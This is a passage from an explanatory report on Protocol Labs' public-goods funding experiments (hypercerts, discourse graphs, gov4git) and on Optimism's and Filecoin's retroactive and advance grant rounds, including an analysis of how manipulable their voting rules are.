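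According to the white paper, evaluators will appear once funders start listening to them and good ones earn a reputation. The contributor replied that nobody would buy certificates before they were valued, or value them before there were buyers. A large funder could solve this by paying for both the certificates and the evaluations, but it would then be doing much of the work the market was supposed to take over.

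### Use since 2023

The Foundation launched hypercerts publicly with Gitcoin, which runs quadratic funding rounds. The sums in later trials were small. According to the Hypercerts Foundation's *Announcements* (2025), these included:

- A retroactive fund at ZuConnect, an event in Istanbul, which collected 17 ETH (Ethereum's currency) by December 2023 and distributed it to contributors through hypercerts.
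- A 2024 Gitcoin round for projects building on hypercerts, in which 35 projects shared $60,000 from Gitcoin, Arbitrum and Protocol Labs, about $1,700 each.
- A 2025 Gitcoin round for nature restoration, with $20,000 in matching funds. Applicants had to give a location and evidence for work done in the previous 18 months.

The 2024 round paid people to build tools for hypercerts, so it is weak evidence that funders wanted to buy impact. The other two used certificates to reward work, but neither tested the trade in the illustration, where an early investor takes a risk and a later funder pays for the success. In March 2024 the Foundation still described rewarding early backers through later funding as an ultimate aim. Its marketplace for buying and selling hypercerts opened later that year.

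The project has since moved away from trading. In 2025 the Hypercerts Foundation rebuilt hypercerts on AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky, and made the blockchain token optional. Its *December 2025* (2025) update explains that actions, evidence and evaluations need to outlast any single application. In an example from the Foundation's documentation, a team restoring mangroves publishes a claim to have restored 50 hectares and adds satellite measurements over the following months. An ecologist attaches an assessment, and a funder could use all of this to decide whether to support the next phase.

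In that example the funder pays for future work based on a good track record, which is closer to an ordinary grant than to an impact market. The objection about harmful projects is then less pressing, since there may be no certificate for speculators to trade. But there is also no longer an investor, who was supposed to pay the team's early costs.

As of 2026 the Hypercerts Foundation develops the protocol with several partners, including Protocol Labs. The protocol's main use case, according to the Foundation's *Collective Intelligence for Funding Impact*, is a crowdfunding platform that Ma Earth is building for thousands of land restoration projects. The Foundation also offers an interface that lets AI agents read records and submit evaluations. In July a talk at DWeb Camp, *Funding Infrastructure on the Open Web* (2026), presented hypercerts as a shared data layer that anybody could build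 a funding mechanism on. Gitcoin's catalogue entry from February, *Impact Certificates (Hypercerts)* (2026), still describes them as blockchain tokens that create a market for completed work.

### Research grants and the Private Retrieval Fund

While the team was designing ways to pay for results, Protocol Labs funded most outside research in the usual way, based on proposals. It began offering research grants in April 2018 and added open grants, which let researchers propose their own topics, in August 2021. By August 2022, it had made 11 awards that year, including five doctoral fellowships, one postdoctoral fellowship and two summer grants (Protocol Labs Research, 2022).

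In July 2022 the programme moved from two rounds a year to four, which Bryson, Silin and Soares expected to speed up decisions (*Streamlining our grantmaking framework*, 2022). The company paused the open grants six months later. Protocol Labs Research described the pause as a temporary shift towards clearly scoped projects that mattered to the company's own work (*Pausing PL Research Open Research Grants*, 2023). The programme's code repository later listed the grants as "indefinitely paused".

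One call that stayed open was for private retrieval, which means fetching data without revealing to the server what you requested. The crude solution is to download the whole database and look up the entry yourself. Researchers are trying to achieve the same privacy much more efficiently, partly with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it.

The Private Retrieval Fund supported this research with a $1.5 million startup grant from Protocol Labs. In its first year or so, it paid out $750,000 to research groups, according to its application on Optimism's *Private Retrieval Fund* page. It reported no overheads because its advisory committee and programme officers were unpaid. In the application, the fund also described itself as a test case for the discussion of public goods funding at Protocol Labs.

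The Private Retrieval Fund then sought retroactive funding for itself in Optimism's third round. Each voter, called a badgeholder, could allocate up to 30 million of Optimism's OP tokens. Under the rules in Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* design, a project needed votes from at least 17 badgeholders and a median vote above 1,500 OP. The fund appeared on seven ballots, so it could not qualify.

It was one of 142 projects, out of 643, that missed one or both requirements, according to *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (Cervone, 2024). The 643 projects received 21,813 votes, an average of 34 each. Badgeholders could give a zero to a project they thought worthless, but most of the more than 100 voters left this one off their ballots. They were judging impact on Optimism, where early research into cryptography had probably had little visible effect yet. Retroactive funding is supposed to help with work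 whose value is uncertain, but this vote took place before the value was clear.

### Discourse graphs

A discourse graph is a set of research notes stored as linked questions, claims and evidence. Joel Chan, who studies how researchers synthesize academic literature, built one about whether bans reduce antisocial behaviour in online forums. Each piece of evidence supports or opposes a claim, and the graph can include opposing claims, so a reader can check the basis for each.

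Miyazono became interested when Chan mentioned in a talk to Miyazono's team that new students in Chan's lab got access to his notes instead of a stack of papers. Matt Akamatsu, a biologist at the University of Washington, extended the method from reading to laboratory work. Members of his lab post hypotheses, requests for experiments and results to a shared graph, and a newcomer can look through it for a manageable first project.

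The main attraction of discourse graphs is that researchers could share results sooner. In Kalil, Miyazono and Akamatsu's *Discourse Graphs and the Future of Science*, Miyazono estimated that a journal article usually takes 6 to 24 months of work, though other researchers could often use the first result within a few months. A graph could also give credit for a single experiment, and it would record the contribution of a researcher who makes excellent materials for other people's studies but never appears as first author.

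Akamatsu reported that students got up to speed faster and that people in his lab needed only one or two weeks to adjust. This is encouraging, but it is one lab's account of its own tool, with no comparison group. The interview includes ideas for testing the method, such as comparing progress in fields that do and don't share notes, but no results from such tests.

The obstacles are mostly about careers. Scientists win jobs and grants with journal articles, so sharing an early result may help a competitor publish first. Notes also make less sense to outsiders than to the colleagues who wrote them. Akamatsu found that his lab's graph had enough context for collaborators but would need more work before a wider audience could use it.

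Both researchers thought language models could help. Akamatsu and others were using annotated papers to train GPT-3, by then an older OpenAI model, to identify claims and evidence. Miyazono hoped that well-structured graphs would in turn make such models less likely to invent scientific facts. Work on the graphs continued after he left Protocol Labs, and the Discourse Graphs project listed a two-day workshop in Denver in February 2025.

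### Gov4git

Gov4git helps communities decide which changes go into a shared project. Programmers commonly use git to record every change to a set of files, but git has no rules about who may approve a change. Petar Maymounkov, a research scientist at Protocol Labs, designed gov4git to store a community's rules and votes in the same history as its files, where anyone can check them.

Protocol Labs developed it with Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, who wanted a large group of volunteers to help write their book on technology and democracy. Plurality's *Plural Management Protocol* proposed that contributors earn credits when the community accepted their changes, or when they correctly predicted the result of a vote on someone else's. They could then spend the credits on deciding which problems to tackle first and which changes to approve. Rewarding correct predictions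 gives people a reason to review others' work, but it may also encourage them to back what they expect to be popular.

After leaving Protocol Labs, Maymounkov offered Gov4Git to the IPFS developers, whose difficulties had largely inspired it. He mentioned a first release and a couple of deployments in *greetings from an alumnus, and invite to trial Gov4Git*. The Gov4Git Foundation later estimated four deployments, about 100 users and a team of 14.

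### The March 2023 plan

At a Funding the Commons event in Lisbon, the Network Research group described how hypercerts, impact evaluators, discourse graphs, research roadmaps and network funds could form a single system. Protocol Labs published the plan, which did not include gov4git, in March 2023. A research roadmap extends a discourse graph to future work by setting out open questions and the steps that might answer them.

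The parts would work together roughly as follows. Researchers and funders draw up a roadmap and find a gap in it. A team works to fill the gap, adds its results to the discourse graph as they come in, and records the work as a hypercert. Once others have had time to use the work, an impact evaluator scores it and a network fund pays for it.

The graph would make the scoring easier. Akamatsu wanted each scientist to have a page showing which later results relied on their contributions, which would come much closer to measuring impact than a count of publications does. Friends could still inflate their records by citing one another. Miyazono proposed counting only contributions that papers in approved journals had cited, directly or through other notes, but this would return some power to the journals, whose influence the graphs were meant to reduce.

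People built and used several of the parts, but the complete system seems never to have run. Hypercerts were used mainly in land restoration, where the 2025 Gitcoin round connected certificates to a funding mechanism. Discourse graphs remained a research tool, without the payments. Roadmaps were supposed to connect the two by identifying work that could become hypercerts, according to the project's website, *Coordinating Foresight with Research Roadmapping*. The latest talk listed there is from May 2023, and the events calendar is still marked "coming soon".

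## Links to Gitcoin and Optimism, and the Filecoin rounds that followed

While testing its own funding mechanisms, Network Goods also brought together people who had built others. The second event in its Funding the Commons series was a two-day online summit in March 2022. Speakers included Scott Moore of Gitcoin, Tom Kalil of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures and Jaan Tallinn, who represented two institutes concerned with catastrophic risks. According to Protocol Labs, speakers also reported on funding experiments begun since the first workshop four months earlier.

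Funding the Commons has since become a separate project. By 2024 it was applying for Filecoin money like other projects, and FIL-RetroPGF, the retroactive programme described below, awarded it 1,903 FIL. It now hosts online town halls, such as *Public Goods Town Hall #9* on journalists, artists and other storytellers. In 2025 it held conferences in San Francisco and Buenos Aires. *Funding the Commons San Francisco 2025* describes a mix of cryptocurrency developers, traditional funders and academics, similar to the 2022 speakers. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) supported the Buenos Aires event, which was about financial infrastructure for real-world uses.

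Protocol Labs also put money into Gitcoin's quadratic funding rounds. Its round for the IPFS and Filecoin ecosystem ran from 8 to 23 June 2022, as part of Gitcoin Grants 14, with a matching pool of $50,000. Filecoin (2022) called quadratic funding "the mathematically optimal way to fund public goods in a democratic community", but that claim does not hold for a fixed pool like this one.

In September 2022 the company backed a round for science projects in Gitcoin Grants 15. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, reports that Gitcoin's rounds had grown from $38,000 in 2019 to $4.4 million by then. The June pool was modest by comparison.

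### Optimism's voting rules

The team compared its 2022 Filecoin pilot with Optimism's first retroactive round. Both used quadratic voting, with 24 badgeholders in Optimism's round and 18 voters in the pilot. dwddao and colleagues said Optimism's badgeholders could not distinguish very valuable projects from moderately valuable ones, and Frehlich made much the same complaint about the pilot.

Optimism then changed its voting rule repeatedly. It allocated money according to the average vote in round 2 and the median vote in rounds 3 and 4, with minimum levels of support and, in round 4, a cap on large awards. It had distributed more than $100 million by the end of round 4 and reserved another $1.3 billion, so a flaw in the rule could be expensive.

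In *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025) looked for such flaws. They assume that each badgeholder has an ideal division of the money and wants the result to be as close to it as possible, measured by the sum of the gaps across all projects. A rule is strategyproof if no badgeholder can get a result closer to their ideal by misreporting it.

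None of Optimism's four rules passes this test. When a rule averages ballots, voters can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one voter wants to split the money 75–25 between two projects, and another wants to give it all to the second. Honest ballots produce a split of 37.5–62.5. If the first voter claims to want 100–0, the result is 50–50, which is closer to what that voter wants.

Medians limit the effect of extreme votes, but under Optimism's round 3 rules a voter could help a project by withdrawing support for it. Optimism counted only the badgeholders who voted on a project and required a minimum median. Suppose three voters give a project 10%, 20% and 50% of their tokens, and the minimum is 30%. The median is 20%, so the project gets nothing. If the voter who gave it 20% leaves it off the ballot, the median of the other two votes is exactly 30% and the project qualifies.

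Opponents of a project can use the same feature to lower its median, which Yu and colleagues call a phantom vote attack. If five badgeholders give a project 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, its median is 30. Two opponents who each give it a tiny fraction of a token lower the median to 20 and keep almost all their tokens for other projects.

Even a plain median has a weakness, because the medians of several projects seldom add up to 100%. Somebody has to rescale them, and a voter can take advantage of the rescaling. Here is an example adapted from Briman and colleagues, with all figures in per cent:

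| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 57 | 24 | 19 |
| Voter 2 | 39 | 48 | 13 |
| Voter 3 | 44 | 9 | 47 |
| Median | 44 | 24 | 19 |
| Rescaled to 100 | 50.6 | 27.6 | 21.8 |

The result is 12.8 points away from voter 1's ideal. If voter 1 instead reports 60, 20 and 20, the rescaled result is 52.4, 23.8 and 23.8, which is only 9.6 points away.

The rule that Briman and colleagues recommend, Majoritarian Phantoms, avoids rescaling. It adds invented votes, called phantoms, to the real ones, with one more phantom than there are voters. With three voters, each project has three real votes and four phantoms, and its share is the median of all seven. The phantoms start at 0% and rise to 100% one after another, at the same pace for every project. The medians rise with them, and the process stops when the medians add up to 100%.

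With the ballots in the table, this happens at 44, 28 and 28, and the result stays the same if voter 1 switches to the dishonest ballot. An earlier proof by Rupert Freeman and co-authors shows that misreporting never helps under this rule.

The drawback of that protection is that the rule favours majorities. If a third of voters want one project to receive all the money, it can end up with less than a third. In Briman and colleagues' simulations, based on Optimism's round 4 with 108 badgeholders and 229 projects, the rule was harder to manipulate, for example by bribing voters, than the alternatives. But its advantages over the median rules were often modest, and it was worse than averaging or quadratic voting at recovering the "true" value of projects. The "true" values in that test came from a random ballot, which the simulation had partly used to generate all the others. The test therefore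 measures how well a rule filters out noise when voters are roughly right on average, and nobody has established that real badgeholders are.

### How a Filecoin round works

Filecoin adopted retroactive funding in 2024. Filecoin's *Unveiling FIL-RetroPGF-1* described the process as "the Optimism template": choose badgeholders, take applications, vote, publish the results, pay the projects and improve the system for the next round. Anyone could nominate a project that had benefited Filecoin in the previous six months. The organisers invited 132 of the nominated projects to apply, and 106 were eligible.

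Badgeholders voted between 24 April and 9 May. According to FIL-RetroPGF's *Badgeholder Manual*, each had 100 votes to distribute in whole numbers, with at most 16 for any project. A zero meant that a project should get no money, while a blank meant that the badgeholder had no view. A project's score was the average of the votes cast on it, and each project needed votes from at least five badgeholders.

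The published results confirm that the organisers used an average rather than a median. The top project scored 5.21 from 14 ballots, while the median of whole numbers is always a whole number or ends in .5. Each point was worth about 837 FIL.

Oddly, zeros counted towards the five-vote minimum, so they could help a project get funded. Chain Base Tools got five ballots and an average of 0.4, or two votes in total, so at least three badgeholders must have given it a zero. It received 335 FIL, according to FIL-RetroPGF's spreadsheet, but would have received nothing if those badgeholders had left it blank.

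Badgeholders could also greatly lower a project's average by giving it zeros. If five badgeholders gave a project 4 votes each, its average was 4. Five more badgeholders could halve that by adding zeros, and each would still have all 100 votes for other projects. The phantom vote attack works the same way, except that it requires a tiny fraction of a token. There is no evidence that anyone deliberately used zeros this way in round 1.

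By round 3, the process had more stages. FIL-RetroPGF's *Timeline* gave projects three weeks from 22 September 2025 to present their work and three more to submit detailed applications, followed by a vote that ended on 21 November. Drips, a platform for funding open-source projects, handled the applications, voting and payments. It pays in a continuous stream instead of a lump sum, and Gitcoin notes that funders can recover the remaining money if there is a dispute. Drips' *FIL-RetroPGF-3 Phase 2 Distribution* included a stream that began on 6 February 2026 and paid about 158,000 FIL a month.

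### Who ran the rounds

FIL-RetroPGF's *Funding and Expenses Breakdown* lists donations of 224,000 FIL for round 1, with 89% from Protocol Labs and 9% from the Filecoin Foundation. The Open Impact Foundation handled the payments, Gitcoin's team adapted the voting software, the hypercerts team issued certificates, and a small organising team did the rest. For round 3, the new Blueshift Foundation took over the administration.

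The rounds are therefore linked to Network Goods through the parent company, its interest in retroactive funding, and the hypercerts. Miyazono had left Protocol Labs by the time the rounds began, and their published records do not credit his team with designing or running them.

Running costs took 12% of the money in round 1, a much smaller share than in the 2022 pilot. This supports Frehlich's expectation that a larger programme would be more efficient. The 12% does not include the badgeholders' time or analysis that other funds paid for.

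FIL-RetroPGF's *Badgeholder Selection* explains that donors could also propose voters, called badgeholders, in proportion to their donations. This would have given Protocol Labs, the main funder, roughly nine in ten invitations. The organisers sent more than 30 invitations and tried to include developers, researchers, storage providers and other groups, but Protocol Labs still largely chose the voters.

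Some funders and operators were also recipients. Titan Network donated 2,000 FIL to round 1, and the projects Titan Network and Titan Storage received 2,750 FIL between them. The Open Impact Foundation received 2,930 FIL as an applicant, on top of its fee. These overlaps make it more important that voters declare their interests, though they are hard to avoid in a small field and don't show that anyone voted improperly.

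### Round 1 and its flat awards

Round 1 distributed 197,120 FIL to 99 of the 106 eligible projects. The top award was 4,365 FIL, for a service that lets applications connect to Filecoin without running their own node. The median was 1,925 FIL, so the top project got only 2.3 times as much as a typical one. In *Reflections on Filecoin's first round of RetroPGF*, Cervone called this a "peanut butter spread".

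The ballots were flat too. Badgeholders cast 751 non-zero votes, with a median of 2, and very few projects received more than 10 votes from any one badgeholder. The pilot had left open whether its flat rewards came from quadratic voting or from the voters' choices. Round 1 counted votes without taking square roots, and its awards were still flat. Its rules may have contributed, since a badgeholder who wanted to give Lotus 30% of the money could give it at most 16 votes. But few badgeholders came close to that limit, so most of the flatness probably came from how they chose to vote.

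The average also didn't reflect how many people supported a project. The news site IPFSNEWS.CN received 35 votes from 8 badgeholders, and Lotus received 56 votes from 13. The news site's average was slightly higher, so it received 3,663 FIL and Lotus received 3,606.

Cervone, a co-founder of the data project Open Source Observer, also compared the awards with the effort behind them and found little correlation. He measured effort in developer months, counting one for each person who made more than three changes to a project's code in a month. In his illustration, a project with 72 developer months gets 5,000 FIL, or about 69 FIL per developer month, while one with 36 gets 4,000 FIL, or about 111. Small teams received more per person than large ones, and Cervone noted the same pattern in Optimism's rounds.

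He argued that if projects differ enormously in effort, they presumably also differ enormously in impact. This is plausible as a rough rule, but effort is an input, and the pilot had already had problems because it based its budget on hours worked. Cervone's count also went back to 2021, while the round covered impact in the previous six months.

The manual's instructions are another reason to expect a weak correlation. Badgeholders were supposed to reward the gap between a project's impact and what it had already earned, and a large team on Protocol Labs salaries might have a big impact but only a small gap. The flat awards could therefore be a fair result, or they could mean voters had too little information to tell projects apart. Applicants supplied 886 links as evidence of their work, in so many different forms that Cervone thought voters had little comparable data.

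### Overlapping claims

The code links also showed that at least three teams claimed some credit for each of several central Filecoin repositories, including Lotus. Titan Network and Titan Storage linked to the same repository as each other. Badgeholders had to work out how to divide credit between the people who maintained the code and a team that had contributed a single change.

Flat voting makes this worse. If badgeholders give nearly every entry 1, 2 or 3 votes, a team that describes its work as two projects can expect more money than if it entered only one. Cervone suggested that the programme limit claims on the same repository and eventually use the hypercerts format to define each contribution more precisely.

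### Rounds 2 and 3

The programme published its awards for all three rounds, which makes it possible to compare them:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIL announced | 200,000 | 300,000 | 585,000 |
| FIL awarded | 197,120 | About 270,300 | About 510,000 |
| Projects | 99 | 97 | 91 |
| Top award | 4,365 | 14,646 | 20,709 |
| Median award | 1,925 | 1,987 | 4,960 |
| Top award ÷ median | 2.3 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
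| Projects sharing the top half | 32 | 23 | 22 |

In round 2, which ended in December 2024, the organisers added up votes instead of averaging them, which favoured projects with broad support. The top award, for the storage software Curio, was more than three times the largest in round 1, while the median award hardly changed. According to FIL-RetroPGF's *Round 2 Results*, Funding the Commons received another award, of 1,953 FIL.

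Returning projects did well in round 2. Gitcoin's case study reports that 60 of them took 92% of the money and lists this as a possible bias towards incumbents. That figure must be wrong, because the 60 largest awards add up to only 86%. Even a high share would not prove bias, since a program that mattered to the network in spring probably still mattered in autumn.

Two figures have been published for round 3. Onkar Date (2025), in *Filecoin RetroPGF Round 3*, announced a pool of 585,000 FIL. In January 2026, Filecoin reported that the round had distributed over 500,000 FIL to 91 projects from 120 applications. The awards on the FIL-RetroPGF list add up to about 510,000 FIL. The difference of about 75,000 FIL is 13% of the pool, close to the share spent on running costs in round 1, so the larger figure was most likely the total raised and the smaller one the amount left for projects.

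The programme did not grow in dollar terms. The organisers valued FIL at $5 in round 1, so the awards were worth about $986,000. The price on 15 January 2026 was $1.57, according to Index.vn's *FIL Distributes 500K Tokens as Network Pivots to Cloud Platform* (2026). At that price, the round 3 awards were worth about $800,000, despite totalling more than two and a half times as many tokens as in round 1. Teams had done the work months earlier, when they could not know how many tokens the vote would give them or what those tokens would be worth.

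In *The Future of Public Goods Funding in Filecoin*, Rekhan and Daniels (2025) promised two more rounds in 2026. Neither seems to have taken place, as the programme's home page (FIL-RetroPGF, *FIL RetroPGF*) has material only for rounds 1 to 3.

### Advance grants

By then most of the money was going to ProPGF, Filecoin's programme of advance grants. A selection committee chooses the projects and pays them as they reach agreed milestones. Rekhan and Daniels described the two programmes as complementary. Advance grants let a small group of experts target important work early, and retroactive awards let more than 50 badgeholders recognise what turned out to be useful.

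ProPGF has made three batches of grants:

| Batch | Applications | Projects funded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2025) | 38 | 14 | $3.68 million |
| 2 (March 2026) | 102 | 16 | $3.22 million |
| 3 (August 2026) | 81 | 19 | Up to about $1.4 million |

Together these come to about ten times the value of the awards in round 3. The difference for a single team can be even larger. Curio received 14,332 FIL in round 3, worth about $22,500 at the January price. Two months later it was awarded $500,000 in advance, Rekhan and Daniels (2026) reported in *Filecoin ProPGF Batch 2 (General Track)*. An advance grant of that size can pay for a team of developers. The retroactive award is closer to a bonus, and few teams would take on a year's work in the hope of getting one.

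*Reflections from ProPGF Batch 1* (Rekhan and Daniels, 2025) acknowledges that the advance programme made payments late and that some teams had to cover costs themselves until it reimbursed them. Reviewers spent between 10 and 60 hours each and complained that the programme had not ranked its goals. Both ProPGF and RetroPGF had relied mostly on narrative reports, which made it hard to tell what the money had achieved. Rekhan and Daniels planned a shared set of metrics for the two programmes.

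Batch 3 was smaller and more cautious. Rekhan and Daniels had expected about $4 million for each batch in 2026. The committee concentrated on what it called the Filecoin Kernel, the functions the network cannot operate without, such as node software, indexing and a public source of random numbers. Filecoin's *ProPGF Batch 3 Call for Builders* had advertised $2 million for outside teams, with separate funding for the kernel. Filecoin (2026) reported 16 kernel grants and only three others, totalling $70,000. It also announced that separate programmes for infrastructure, research and revenue would replace the batches.

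Identifying what the network depends on is easier than measuring how much good each project has done, and it suits a funder with less to spend. But it moves away from the original appeal of retroactive funding, that builders could try something a committee would not have chosen.

Sejal Rekhan also wrote *Three Fundamental Problems* with three co-authors. The paper sets out a research agenda for the field, built around when to release money, whose preferences should guide it, and how to measure the results. The first problem arose in Round 3, which covered work from November 2024 onwards, so some teams waited more than a year to be paid.

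One of the agenda's proposals is an allocation bond, in which the people who choose projects would put up their own money, earn a profit if a later evaluation found a large impact, and lose their stake if it did not. This could give a selection committee a reason to choose carefully, but it needs reliable evaluation, which neither Filecoin programme has yet had. In reply to a reader, dwddao suggested tracking simpler things in the meantime, such as how long money sits idle, how many hours applicants spend for each dollar they receive, and how many builders leave when their funding ends. Octant, another funder of Ethereum projects, is collecting data to compare continuous payments with one-off grants.
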